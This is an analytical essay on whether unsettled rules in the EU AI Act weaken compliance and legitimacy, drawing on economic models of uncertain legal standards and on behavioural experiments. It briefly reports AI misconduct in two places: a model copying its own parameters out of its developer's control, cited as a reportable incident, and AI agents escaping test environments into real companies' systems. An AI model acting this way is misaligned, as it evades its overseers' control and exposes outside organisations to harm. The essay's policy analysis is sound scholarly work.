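# Unresolved rules as a harm in themselves in frontier AI oversight

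## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that develops one of the most capable AI models must report "serious incidents" to the European Commission. The Act defines that phrase for AI systems, the finished products that people use, but nobody has settled what it covers for a model.

A rule is unresolved if it binds, or is due to bind, while a question needed to apply it has no authoritative answer. Much of the law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, is unresolved in this sense. Complaints about such rules tend to mix a worry about what the rule will require with a claim that the uncertainty itself does harm, because companies comply less and regulators lose standing even if the eventual answer is sensible.

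A test of that claim would hold a rule's content and enforcement constant, vary only whether and for how long the rule stays unsettled, and check whether compliance or legitimacy falls. Content means what the rule requires once settled, including how strict it is. If *C*(*q*, *e*, *u*) is the level of compliance with a rule of content *q*, under enforcement *e*, that is unsettled to degree *u*, then the independent effect of unsettledness on compliance is *C*(*q*, *e*, *u*) − *C*(*q*, *e*, 0). Here *q* has to cover both the content companies expect and the content they finally get.

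Suppose one company knows that it must report incidents within ten days. Another knows only that the deadline will fall between four and sixteen days, with ten as its best guess, and the regulator later announces ten. If the second company reports less dependably in the meantime, the difference in their reporting is the independent effect of the unresolved rule. The effect can also be overcompliance, which means doing more than the settled rule would require. For example, the second company may report everything within four days to be safe.

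Overcompliance and undercompliance can only be measured against a settled rule, and much of the AI Act does not have one yet. In September 2026, during a dispute over which incidents OpenAI had to report, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* noted that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Until that is settled, outsiders who count the reports cannot easily tell how many are missing.

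Legitimacy, the belief of regulated companies and the public that an authority is entitled to be obeyed, needs to be measured separately from compliance, which is conduct, because one can change without the other. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, attributed rule-following to intrinsic respect for rules, outside incentives, social expectations and concern for others, and tested this explanation in online experiments with 14,034 people. If fear of a fine keeps conduct steady while respect declines, a study that measures only conduct will miss the decline.

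### The AI Act in outline

Most of the examples come from the AI Act, because it is the first comprehensive law on AI and large parts of it are unfinished. It treats systems and models separately. A model is the trained program, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, and a system is a product built around a model.

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk for AI systems, from practices that the Act bans to uses that it leaves alone. High-risk systems are one level below the banned practices. They include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, as well as safety components in infrastructure and medical devices. Their rules do not apply yet, because the AI Omnibus, a 2026 amending regulation, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

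A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers of systemic-risk models, the most advanced tier, have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate models. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these providers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. The Commission alone enforces the model rules, through its AI Office, and can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

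A provider can consult several documents to learn what these duties mean in practice, but they carry very different weight. Commission guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Code of Practice contains concrete measures and is voluntary to sign. A provider that follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance, and the AI Office then mainly checks whether the provider is following the Code.

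European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, a presumption the Code does not give. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models.

### Four kinds of unresolved rule

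"Serious incident" is an example of an undefined term or threshold. The AI Office's July 2025 guidelines narrowed its meaning by counting serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own parameters out of the company's control, and any malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to one of the harms in the definition for systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that there is still no obvious reporting deadline when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but does no measurable damage. The European Commission (2025) drafted detailed guidance on incident reporting that September, but wrote it for high-risk systems and expressly left out the duty on models.

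Pending guidance is a different problem, because the law may be complete while the guidance needed to apply it is late or provisional. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reported that the Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. A company can learn from a draft what the authority is thinking, but it relies on the draft at its own risk.

When a rule's start date moves, a company may know exactly what the rule requires and still not know when to start spending on compliance. The postponement of the high-risk rules favored companies that had waited over those that had prepared on time.

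The remaining kind is disputed authority, or doubt about who may enforce a rule and how far that power reaches. After several AI agents got out of test environments and into real companies' systems, the EU maintained that its existing rules were sufficient, but legal experts questioned how far its powers extend (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

These all differ from an open standard, which lawmakers leave general on purpose so that its meaning can emerge case by case. "Reasonable care" is the classic example, and the AI Act's requirement of an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for systemic-risk models is another. That duty makes sense without a published definition of "adequate" because it consists of judging what is adequate for a given model. As a rough test, a rule is unresolved if someone still owes the company an answer, such as a deadline, a draft or a promised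 standard.

The test does not classify every case clearly. The word "adequate" is open by design, but the Act also provides for harmonised standards that could specify what adequate security involves. A new open standard with no decided cases also leaves a company about as uncertain as an undefined term would.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Researchers cannot observe the AI Act in both finished and unfinished form under the same conditions. They have to compare rules, companies or periods that also differ in other ways, and three of those differences tend to accompany unsettled rules.

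Companies react to the rule they expect as well as to their uncertainty about it. *Follow the Pipeline*, a study of American firms and the proposed regulations that concerned them, found that firms with more exposure to pending proposals cut capital investment, built up cash and spent more on lobbying. These effects came from the proposals that were more likely to become final rules, which firms had the least reason to doubt. At least part of what the study measured is therefore sensible preparation for an expected rule rather than a response to uncertainty, and firms would have prepared for a settled rule too.

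Hard questions also stay open longest. The Act defines a general-purpose model in broad words and gives no specific test. In its guidelines, the European Commission said models vary too widely for a precise list of qualifying capabilities to be feasible. It gave an indicative criterion instead, which is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model that only transcribes speech is excluded however much compute it used, and a smaller model is included if it proves unusually general. So a researcher who finds worse compliance with long-unsettled rules may blame the delay when those rules were just harder to follow.

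Weak enforcement is the third confounding factor. The duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A provider that did too little in the first year might have been confused by the rules, or might have noticed that nobody could punish it. Unclear rules and weak enforcement also often share a cause, since an understaffed authority will probably be slow with both guidance and inspections. If compliance improved after August 2026, the reason would still be hard to identify, because enforcement began while the AI Office was also clarifying the rules.

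### What each kind of evidence can isolate

Economic models deal with all three problems by assumption. A modeller can fix the expected rule and the chance of punishment, increase the uncertainty, and derive what a rational company would do. The result shows the expected direction of the effect and the conditions under which it should occur, but not whether real companies behave that way or how large the effect is.

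Experimental evidence comes closest to matching the definition. *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* (Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema, 2023) reports an experiment in which American online workers moved a circle past a traffic light. The one stated rule was to wait until the light turned green. Waiting cost them money every second, and nobody was punished for going early. For some participants the light went straight from red to green after twelve seconds, while for others it showed yellow for the last three of those seconds. Among people who saw no one else's behaviour, 58% waited for green when there was no yellow light and 39% when there was. The rule, the payoffs and the lack of enforcement were the same in both versions, so the drop of 19 percentage points was due to the ambiguity of the yellow light.

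Some participants may have taken yellow as half a permission, in which case the content they perceived had also shifted. The experiment has larger limits. It involved individuals and about a pound each, with no company that had a legal department and no regulator who might one day clarify the matter. It also didn't vary how long the ambiguity lasted, so it bears on whether ambiguity matters but not on whether three years of it are worse than three months.

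Data on companies capture real stakes and real delays, but researchers can rarely observe what companies expect a rule to say and have to infer it from a proposal's odds of adoption. In administrative law, courts can hear a complaint that an agency has taken too long even when no final rule exists, so judges have had to consider delay as a grievance separate from a rule's content. Their judgments contain arguments about harm but do not measure it.

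The record of the AI Act is the most direct evidence on frontier developers but also the least controlled, because it covers only a handful of companies and one law, and all three confounding factors change together. It can show who did what before and after each clarification. Disputes over jurisdiction are a slightly cleaner test, because it can be unclear who enforces a rule while its text stays the same, but rival authorities usually differ in how strict they intend to be. Research on legitimacy adds evidence that conduct can't provide about what people think of an authority that leaves its rules unfinished.

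### Three positions

Those who see unresolved rules as a separate harm argue that a vague duty gives every company an excuse. A manager who would never break a clear rule can adopt the reading that suits the business, and competitors who notice will do the same. Companies that want to comply also lose money guessing what the rule requires. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a Commission FAQ that collected practical questions as basic as how compute thresholds work and who is responsible for a modified model. If they are right, a regulator should often publish an imperfect answer early.

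A rival view is that the harm comes from the content of the rules or from weak enforcement. A company that dislikes a strict rule has good reason to phrase its objection as a request for clarity, and a company that expects no inspection will neglect a clear rule as readily as a vague one. Some who blame weak enforcement want the existing law applied in full, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support this. On this view, a regulator with few staff should assign them to investigations before guidance, and expect fewer arguments about wording once it starts issuing fines.

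Others think some openness is useful. A definition fixed in 2024 would have become outdated, and the European Commission does not treat the "high-impact capabilities" that mark out systemic-risk models as a fixed level, since the most advanced models keep changing. Doubt may also make people careful. Molleman and colleagues thought this plausible enough that they declined to predict the direction of their experiment's result. A developer that reports borderline incidents because it is unsure where the line is may give the AI Office more information than it would get under a precise rule. That benefit depends on the developer reporting when it is unsure, and the traffic-light result is a reason to doubt that it will when compliance is costly and punishment is unlikely.

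## Economic models of uncertain legal standards

Doubt about a rule can make a company cautious, because it wants a margin of safety, or careless, because it might get away with doing less. Economists have modelled these effects since the 1980s. The best-known model comes from Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. Two related articles were published, Craswell and Calfee's *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and a more formal treatment in 1986.

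In the model, a company chooses and pays for a level of care without knowing exactly how much the law requires. It does know which levels are possible and how likely each one is. A court or regulator later settles the requirement, and the company pays a penalty only if it took less care than required. The company is risk-neutral, meaning that it considers only its average cost and would pay nothing extra to avoid a gamble.

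Suppose a company takes an amount of care *x*, which costs 1 per unit, and pays a penalty *S* if the requirement turns out to be higher than *x*. If the probability of that is *P*(*x*), the company chooses the *x* that minimizes its expected cost, *x* + *S* × *P*(*x*).

### A worked example

Suppose the penalty is 15, each unit of care costs 1, and the regulator detects every violation. If the company knows that the law requires 10 units of care, it takes 10, because that costs less than the penalty. Now suppose the requirement is equally likely to be anywhere from 8 to 12. Taking 10 units would leave a 50% chance of the penalty, for an expected cost of 10 + 7.5 = 17.5. The company does better by taking 12 units, which costs 12 and removes the risk.

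With a range from 6 to 14, the company takes 14 units of care for the same reason. With a range from 4 to 16, the safe level costs 16, so the company is better off taking no care and paying the 15. A level in between doesn't help, since 10 units would cost 17.5 on average.

| Possible requirement | Care chosen, penalty 15 | Care chosen, penalty 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 to 12 | 12 | 12 |
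| 6 to 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 to 16 | 0 | 16 |

The average requirement is 10 in every row. If the regulator eventually announces 10, the independent effect of the unresolved rule at a penalty of 15 is +2, +4 and −10 across the three rows. In the third row, the company takes zero care, meaning no care beyond what it would take anyway for its own reasons. Doubling the penalty to 30 reverses that result, because a care level of 16 now costs far less than the penalty, and the company overcomplies by 6. The same uncertainty can therefore have a small or large effect, depending on the penalty for a violation.

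The drop from 14 to 0 is sudden because every level in the range is equally likely. If levels near the middle are more likely than those at the edges, conduct changes more smoothly. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, reran a simulation from the 1986 article in which a company chooses how much risk to take. The ideal amount is 500, and the legal limit follows a bell curve centred there. When the curve's standard deviation (its spread) was 1, the company chose 497. At 100 it chose a much more cautious 407. At 400 it was back at 500, and at 1,000 it chose 626.

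Craswell and Calfee concluded in their 1986 article, quoted in Stevenson's *Toward a New Theory of Notice and Deterrence* (2004), that uncertainty will normally cause "too much deterrence rather than too little" if it is "not too large" and centres on the ideal level. Raskolnikov largely agrees. In the simulation, undercompliance begins at a spread where even a company that takes the maximum risk has about an 11% chance of being within the law. He considers that unrealistic, because even a vague law plainly forbids some conduct.

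His objection is weaker for the duty to report serious incidents with AI models, because a company that reports misbehaviour only when it causes measurable damage could turn out to have read the rule correctly. When a rule can plausibly be read as requiring nothing, companies are much more likely to undercomply, unless the penalty is large.

### Why doubt pulls both ways

Calfee and Craswell derived these results for accident law, where the penalty often equals the harm a company causes. They measured conduct by the amount of risk taken rather than the amount of care. Let *r* be that risk, *L*(*r*) the expected harm, *P*(*r*) the probability that the company is liable, and *r\** the level of risk that is best for society. A prime marks how fast a quantity grows as *r* increases. At *r\**, the company's gain from taking slightly more risk is

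[1 − *P*(*r\**)] × *L*′(*r\**) − *P*′(*r\**) × *L*(*r\**)

The company undercomplies if this difference is positive and overcomplies if it is negative. The first term is the extra harm that the company expects not to pay for, because it may escape liability. The second is the cost of being more likely to pay for all the harm, including harm it would have caused even within the law. Older models of deterrence left out the second term because they assumed a fixed chance of punishment, but under a vague rule a company can lower that chance by behaving better.

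Companies therefore overcomply only if barely missing the standard means paying a large sum at once. Calfee and Craswell also considered a rule under which a violator pays only for the harm beyond what the law would have allowed. A near miss then costs almost nothing, so any uncertainty leads to undercompliance. They calculated that a regulator can correct for this by dividing the penalty by the probability of liability at the ideal level of compliance.

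Calfee and Craswell found that when companies are liable for the harm they cause, undercompliance is most likely if the ideal level of care reduces the risk of an accident almost to zero. The expected harm at that level is small, and so is the expected payment for falling just short of it. This matters for frontier AI because the worst harms probably call for that level of care. Fines under the AI Act punish the breach of a duty whether or not harm follows, and the Commission could set them high enough that falling just short of the standard would sharply raise a company's expected penalty.

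A regulator that can't narrow the range of possible requirements can offset the uncertainty by shifting the whole range. In the worked example, a company facing a range of 4 to 16 and a penalty of 15 takes no care at all. If the regulator lowers the range to 2 to 14, the safe level costs 14, which is less than the penalty, so the company takes 14 units of care. Calfee and Craswell confirmed that tightening a standard can worsen compliance in this way, but added that very little is known about how changing a stated standard affects what courts actually require.

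### Large fines and doubtful detection

Most violations of real rules may go undetected. If the regulator detects a violation with probability *p*, a risk-neutral company compares the cost of care with an expected penalty of *p* × *S*. In the worked example, a penalty of 30 with a 50% chance of detection has the same effect as a certain penalty of 15, so a company facing a range of 4 to 16 again takes no care. If the chance of detection falls below one in three, the expected penalty is less than 10, and the company ignores even a perfectly clear rule. Similarly, companies in Raskolnikov's model evade the law once the chance of detection falls below roughly 10%.

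This limits the claim that unresolved rules do harm by themselves. When the expected penalty is low, uncertainty has no independent effect, as those who blame weak enforcement would expect. When the penalty is very high, uncertainty makes companies overcomply. Uncertainty stops a company that would have complied from doing so only if the expected penalty is between these extremes.

The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of annual worldwide turnover, or about eleven days of sales. If a developer thinks it has a one in twenty chance of having to pay that maximum, its expected fine is about half a day's sales. Complying with a duty that would delay a major release by several weeks could easily cost more. Damage to the company's reputation would add to the expected cost of breaking the rule, but is hard to quantify.

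The chance of detection also varies among the Act's duties. Anyone can see whether a provider has published a summary of its training data, but the AI Office may first learn of an incident inside a company from the company's own report, and a company that stays silent may never face questions about it. The models therefore predict that a vague duty should make companies cautious when outsiders can check compliance, but may lead to very little caution when the duty is to disclose something hidden.

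Some companies will be more cautious than these calculations suggest. Calfee and Craswell showed that risk aversion, a willingness to pay extra to avoid a gamble, strengthens the pull toward overcompliance when there is a cliff. Large companies with many shareholders are usually modelled as risk-neutral, but a developer that depends on its next round of funding may be unwilling to risk a public finding that it broke the law. Stevenson argues that people stay further from a prohibition when they are unsure where it begins, and that this is mostly beneficial in criminal law because conduct close to a crime is seldom valuable. His argument fits incident reporting well, since an unnecessary report does little harm, but it fits decisions about releasing models less well, because withholding a useful model is a real loss.

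### Compliance as a probability

Calfee and Craswell compared companies' conduct with a social ideal. Raskolnikov, a tax scholar at Columbia, objected that for many rules nobody knows what the ideal is. American tax law, for instance, gives favorable treatment to some companies that transfer "substantially all" of their assets in a reorganization, and no theory explains which percentage is best. He proposed measuring compliance by the probability that an authority would accept a company's position as lawful.

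In his model, a company seeks a benefit *b*, such as a tax exemption, and spends *C*(*x*) on compliance effort *x*. It keeps the benefit with probability *F*(*x*), so its expected gain is *b* × *F*(*x*) − *C*(*x*). He initially assumes that detection is certain and that a company whose position fails loses only the benefit.

His main result is that clearer rules bring more compliant positions, even when companies respond with less effort. In one simulation, effort was 0.58 under a very uncertain standard, 0.60 under a moderately uncertain one and 0.55 under a fairly clear one, while the probability that the company's position was lawful rose from 70% to 84% to 98%. He argued that regulators who believe vagueness keeps companies honest are judging by effort when they should be judging by compliance. They see effort fall after they clarify a rule and conclude that companies have become more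 aggressive, when in fact companies no longer need such a wide margin.

This result rests on simulations rather than a proof. Raskolnikov reanalyzed forty scenarios with symmetric uncertainty published by Calfee and Craswell, and in nine of them the pattern reversed at very high levels of uncertainty. He set those cases aside as unrealistic, again reasoning that some conduct should be plainly illegal.

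Part of the improvement also occurs without any change in conduct. A company that takes 12 units of care has a two in three chance of being lawful if the requirement lies between 4 and 16, and is certain to be lawful if it lies between 8 and 12. This matters little for a tax rule, where the aim is compliance. But a regulator worried about dangerous AI models cares about how well a company tests and secures them, and a clearer rule may reduce that effort.

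Raskolnikov also argued that lawyers' readings of a vague rule drift in their clients' favour the longer it goes unresolved. He called this argument somewhat speculative, because legal advice is confidential and he relied on his own experience and conversations with other lawyers. Lawyers who work on the same vague rule tend to settle on a common reading and grow sure of it, even without guidance from the authorities, while their clients prefer cheaper readings. For example, lawyers might first advise that transferring 80% of assets probably counts as "substantially all". If the tax authority does not challenge those deals, the lawyers begin to treat 80% as certainly enough and to approve lower figures with some confidence. Raskolnikov called this a one-way ratchet. In an example that he admitted was extreme, lawyers come to believe that a standard centred on 50% is centred on 30%, and the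 probability that their clients' positions are lawful falls from 91% to 19%.

The ratchet is the only mechanism in these models that makes a long delay worse than a short one. It could operate quickly in frontier AI because a few developers face the same questions and can see much of what the others publish about their safety practices. If one of them leaves a certain kind of incident unreported and nobody at the AI Office objects, the rest may conclude that they needn't report it either. But a small industry is also easy to watch. Raskolnikov noted that a regulator who isn't ready to settle a question can stop the drift by repeating that the question is still open. The US Securities and Exchange Commission did this in 1999, when it told companies not to assume that accounting misstatements below 5% were immaterial.

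Lenient penalty rules add to the problem. Under American tax law, a company whose tax position is rejected often pays no penalty if the position had "substantial authority", which tax lawyers take to mean a chance of success between about 30% and 50%. Suppose the worked example included a similar defence, under which a company pays nothing if its position had at least a one in three chance of being right. The company would take 9.3 units of care with a range of 8 to 12, 8.7 with a range of 6 to 14, and 8 with a range of 4 to 16. Every level of uncertainty would now lead to undercompliance, and a wider range would lead to more of it. An authority that is reluctant to fine companies for misreading a rule it left vague is in effect offering this defence.

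### What uncertainty costs companies

A company can dislike uncertainty without complying any less. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov asked how uncertainty affects companies' costs, and distinguished uncertainty about what the law means, the facts, the chance of detection and the size of the sanction.

In one economic model, uncertainty about the law or the facts makes a company worse off if regulators pursue serious violations more often than slight ones, or if penalties grow with the size of the violation. This is because the company gains nothing from having far exceeded a standard that turns out much lower than expected, but has committed a serious violation if the standard turns out much higher.

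If the worked example uses a charge of 2 for each unit of shortfall instead of a fixed penalty, the company takes exactly 10 units of care at every level of uncertainty. Its expected cost still rises, from 10 with a known rule to 11, 12 and 13 as the range widens. A higher charge would lead to overcompliance and a lower one to undercompliance. Penalties of this kind have no cliff, and care does not suddenly collapse to zero.

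Industry complaints about unsettled rules are limited evidence about compliance. Baker and Raskolnikov cite a Grant Thornton survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, in which three quarters said they would accept higher taxes in exchange for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. These companies are probably sincere, since uncertainty does cost them money. But companies would give the same answer whether or not they comply fully, so the survey doesn't show whether unsettled rules reduce compliance.

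In their model, doubt about detection or the size of the sanction is harmless. A company that thinks the chance of inspection is equally likely to be 20% or 40% behaves as though it were 30%. For the AI Act, this suggests that the Commission could keep its inspection plans to itself with little harm to companies while it clarifies what the duties mean. The result assumes that companies are risk-neutral, and it applies only to doubt around a given average. A low average chance of detection weakens compliance whether or not companies know what it is.

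Baker and Raskolnikov found that companies benefit from vague law in one setting, where a regulator must approve projects in advance and mainly approves those that exceed the standard by a wide margin. If the standard turns out to be very demanding, the company would have been refused anyway, but if it turns out to be very lenient, the company's chance of approval goes up. The AI Act does not require approval before a general-purpose model goes on the market, so this result would matter only under a licensing system, and even then it would not show that the public benefits.

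### The case for uncertainty

The stronger arguments for uncertainty concern society as a whole. Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, considers an authority that must set a legal limit without knowing how much each company would gain from exceeding it. His example is an EU competition rule that exempts certain agreements between companies with market shares below 30%. If everyone could measure market shares exactly, every company under 30% would make such agreements and every company over 30% would avoid them, regardless of how much each stood to gain.

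Companies can't predict exactly what market share the Commission will find. Suppose the fine is 10. A company with a true share of 25% might face a 20% chance of being found over the line, so it goes ahead only if the agreement is worth more than 2. A company with a true share of 35% might face an 80% chance, so it goes ahead only if the agreement is worth more than 8. Uncertainty therefore deters companies just below the line that have little to gain, and leads companies just above it to go ahead if they have a lot to gain. Lang shows that this raises total welfare if the authority has put the line in the right place.

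The result relies on Lang's assumption that, among companies in similar circumstances, those with more to gain do not cause more harm. This assumption is doubtful for frontier AI. The capabilities that make a general-purpose model valuable may also make it dangerous, so the developer with the strongest commercial reason to go ahead may be the one whose model most needs scrutiny. Part of a developer's gain may also come from beating a rival to market, which benefits the company more than the public. If so, uncertainty would still sort companies by how much they have to gain, but that would no longer be a good way to decide who should proceed.

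Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2026), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, published in the Journal of Legal Studies, make a different argument, based on how much the cost of taking care varies among the people a rule covers. Ideally, the law would require more care from people with lower costs, but a single clear standard can't do this. In the running example from the 2024 working-paper version, the standard is 1 unit of care, which is right for a person with average costs. Someone whose costs are a quarter of the average should ideally take 2 units, and someone whose costs are double the average should take about 0.7. Under a known standard both take exactly 1, because less would make them liable and more would gain them nothing.

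Uncertainty breaks up this bunching at the legal line, an effect called the smoothing channel. When nobody knows exactly where the line is, a little more care always lowers the chance of liability a little. People who can take care easily therefore take more, and those who find it harder take less, so conduct moves closer to what is best for each of them.

The projection channel works through people's guesses about what the law requires. Someone told to take "reasonable" care has to estimate what is reasonable for a typical person, and the best evidence may be their own situation. People who find care easy will tend to think others do too and expect a demanding standard, while those who find it burdensome will expect a lenient one. Both groups misjudge the law, but their mistakes are useful because they lead people to take more care when it is easier for them.

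The benefits depend on the amount of uncertainty. In simulations of smoothing, a little uncertainty raised the total cost of accidents because people overcomplied. A moderate amount lowered it almost to the ideal, and a great deal raised it above its level with no uncertainty. The published version concludes that uncertainty improves incentives for people with unusually high or low costs and worsens them for those in the middle, so the overall effect depends on the mix of people.

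The underlying problem does exist in AI, since a developer with thousands of staff can evaluate a model more cheaply than a new developer can. Smoothing could therefore help in principle. But its benefit is that the state does not have to learn about each person it regulates. Doing so would be prohibitively expensive for millions of drivers, but it is manageable for a few AI developers. The AI Office can ask each developer what its safety work costs and set its expectations accordingly.

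Projection applies poorly to frontier AI because it depends on companies knowing little about one another, and frontier developers follow each other's work closely. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci also point out that projection backfires for a standard such as "abnormally dangerous", because people used to dangerous work will think it normal. A developer of highly capable models could misjudge which risks are serious in the same way. Self-serving bias, the tendency to believe that the law permits whatever suits oneself, would have a similar effect.

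### A handful of companies

Calfee and Craswell assume that a company can't influence the eventual requirement. That is reasonable for one driver among millions, but a leading AI developer can influence it. If the authority later bases its standard of adequacy on current practice, a company that overcomplies now raises the standard it will have to meet. Raskolnikov acknowledged that market practice can affect how a government reads its own rules, but left it out of his analysis. This effect gives frontier developers a reason not to overcomply that is missing from the simple model.

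Frontier developers can also ask the regulator what a rule means, which few drivers can do. A company that wants to comply can easily reduce its uncertainty, while one that prefers a lenient reading may choose not to ask. The models also leave out the option of postponing the decision until the rule is clearer, because each company chooses only once.

Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci add up expected costs across a large population. This makes sense for ordinary accidents, where one person's extra care can offset another's carelessness, but it is less suitable when a single failure could do irreversible damage. Suppose two developers face the range of 4 to 16 and a penalty of 30. The first is sure that the regulator would detect a violation, and the second puts the chance at 50%. The first would choose a care level of 16 and the second would choose 0. Their average care is 8, not far below the 10 that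 a settled rule would require, but the public is exposed to whatever the second developer releases.

Raising the penalty after an irreversible disaster would be useless, and a fine can never exceed what the company can pay. Calfee and Craswell's proposed remedies would have to work through fines for breaches that precede any harm, such as a missing risk assessment or an unreported incident. Those fines can deter only if the regulator finds the breach in time.

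## Experiments on vague rules and obedience

In the economic models, uncertainty has no effect on compliance when nobody punishes violations. In the traffic-light experiment, however, a yellow light cut compliance from 58% to 39% even though participants faced no penalty. Many people obeyed for reasons other than fear of a fine, and ambiguity weakened those reasons.

### Obedience without punishment

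Molleman and colleagues recruited 3,226 Americans through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and gave 1,620 of them the traffic-light task. Each participant started with 20 points, worth £1 in total, and lost a point every second until reaching the finish line. Participants who left on yellow kept 15 pence more than if they had waited three more seconds for green.

The yellow light did not change how many people ran the red light outright. The whole drop in compliance came from people who moved in the last three seconds, after they had waited nine seconds and lost 45 pence. Ambiguity mainly affected people who had been giving up money to follow the rule.

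Some participants also saw how an earlier participant had moved. Without a yellow light, 47% waited for green after seeing this person run the red light immediately, and 39% after seeing the person wait nine seconds and then run it. A good example had a weaker effect, raising compliance from 58% to 64%. The yellow light reduced compliance at least as much as a bad example did, but the two together reduced it little more than either alone. The researchers suggest that some people break a rule as soon as they have one excuse, while others obey or disobey regardless. Even when the light turned yellow and the earlier participant had run the red, 31% waited for green.

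Among people who saw someone leave at nine seconds, compliance was about the same with and without the yellow light, so removing the ambiguity would have made almost no difference. If companies behave similarly, a regulator that clarifies a rule after competitors have visibly begun to bend it may win back little compliance. But one anonymous stranger is a poor stand-in for an industry, and clarification might also change what the competitors do.

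The other 1,606 participants judged the task without playing it. They rated how socially appropriate it was to move at different moments, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 4 (very appropriate). They could earn £1 by matching another participant's rating, which encouraged them to report the shared norm rather than their private opinion. Moving at nine seconds scored 1.81 on average when the light was still red and 2.49 when it had turned yellow, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. They also guessed how many people would wait for green. Their average guess was 55% without the yellow light and 48% with it, so they expected ambiguity to reduce compliance, but by much less than it did.

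Strictly speaking, the rule did cover the yellow light, because yellow is not green. The experiment therefore measured how readily people use an excuse that the rule's text doesn't support. An unresolved rule gives them a better excuse, because even an honest reader can't tell what it requires. It could lead to more rule-bending than the yellow light did, although people who act on a plausible reading are also less clearly in the wrong.

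Ambiguity may also do no damage unless people have a motive to exploit it. Feldman and Harel (2008) compared precise legal rules with open standards in *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms*. Compliance was similar when participants knew nothing about what other people did, but differed once the experimenters added information about social norms. A second study found a similar pattern for self-interest. As in the traffic-light task, evidence that others disobeyed had a much stronger effect than evidence that they obeyed. Waiting for green always cost money in that task, so Molleman and colleagues did not test ambiguity without a motive to exploit it. If Feldman and Harel are right, vagueness matters least for duties that a company has no particular reason to avoid.

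The traffic-light participants were anonymous, and people might bend rules less if others could see them. A field study of a clear rule suggests that this depends on who is watching. Hoeppner (2021), in *List of Publications & Research Projects*, summarises a study with Marco Fabbri that observed cyclists at a red light they could safely ignore. About 60% rode through. The presence of adults hardly changed that figure, but it fell to about 10% when children were there. In a follow-up survey, most participants said they would stop to set a good example.

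### When breaking the rule can cost money

The traffic-light task could reveal undercompliance but not overcompliance, because waiting after the light turned green achieved nothing. Hoeppner and Laura Lyhs allowed for both in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, a laboratory experiment first published as a working paper in Jena in 2016. Participants chose a level of activity without knowing exactly where the legal limit lay, and the experimenters varied the range in which it could fall.

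The level of activity followed a U shape as uncertainty grew. Participants overcomplied when there was a little uncertainty, choosing less activity than the efficient amount, and undercomplied when there was a lot, choosing more. This pattern matches Craswell and Calfee's prediction and the results of Raskolnikov's simulation.

Other results fit the theory less well. A model of identical companies implies that slight uncertainty leads them all to add the same small margin. In the laboratory, even the smallest uncertainty made individual choices so erratic that the standard no longer coordinated behaviour. The share of participants who chose the compliant level also fell steadily as uncertainty increased. A regulator that looked only at averages could see mild overcompliance while some individuals were already over the limit. The study was still listed among Hoeppner's working papers in 2021,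 so it supports the U shape less strongly than a published and replicated experiment would.

The source of the doubt also matters. Suppose the fine for an act is €1,000. In one case, the law clearly forbids the act and the authority catches half of those who do it. In the other, the authority catches everyone, but a court has only a 50% chance of finding the act illegal. The expected fine is €500 either way, so a risk-neutral company should treat the two cases alike.

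Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, tested whether people's willingness to comply depends on why a sanction is uncertain. Several hundred students in Israel and the United States each answered questions about one version of a hypothetical scenario. All versions had the same expected sanction but differed in the source of the uncertainty. Students were less willing to comply when they were unsure what the law meant than when the law was clear and enforcement was imperfect.

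Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to separating the effect of unclear law from that of weak enforcement, which nobody could do using the AI Act's first year. It counts against the view that vagueness matters only because it lowers the expected fine, but it doesn't show that the students were twisting the law to suit themselves. Going ahead is certainly a violation when the law clearly forbids it but may be lawful when the law is unclear, so even someone who obeys out of respect for the law has less reason to hold back when it is unclear. Whichever motive the students had, settling the law could improve compliance without more inspections. The motive matters more for penalties, because punishing an honest misreading is harder to justify than punishing a self-serving one.

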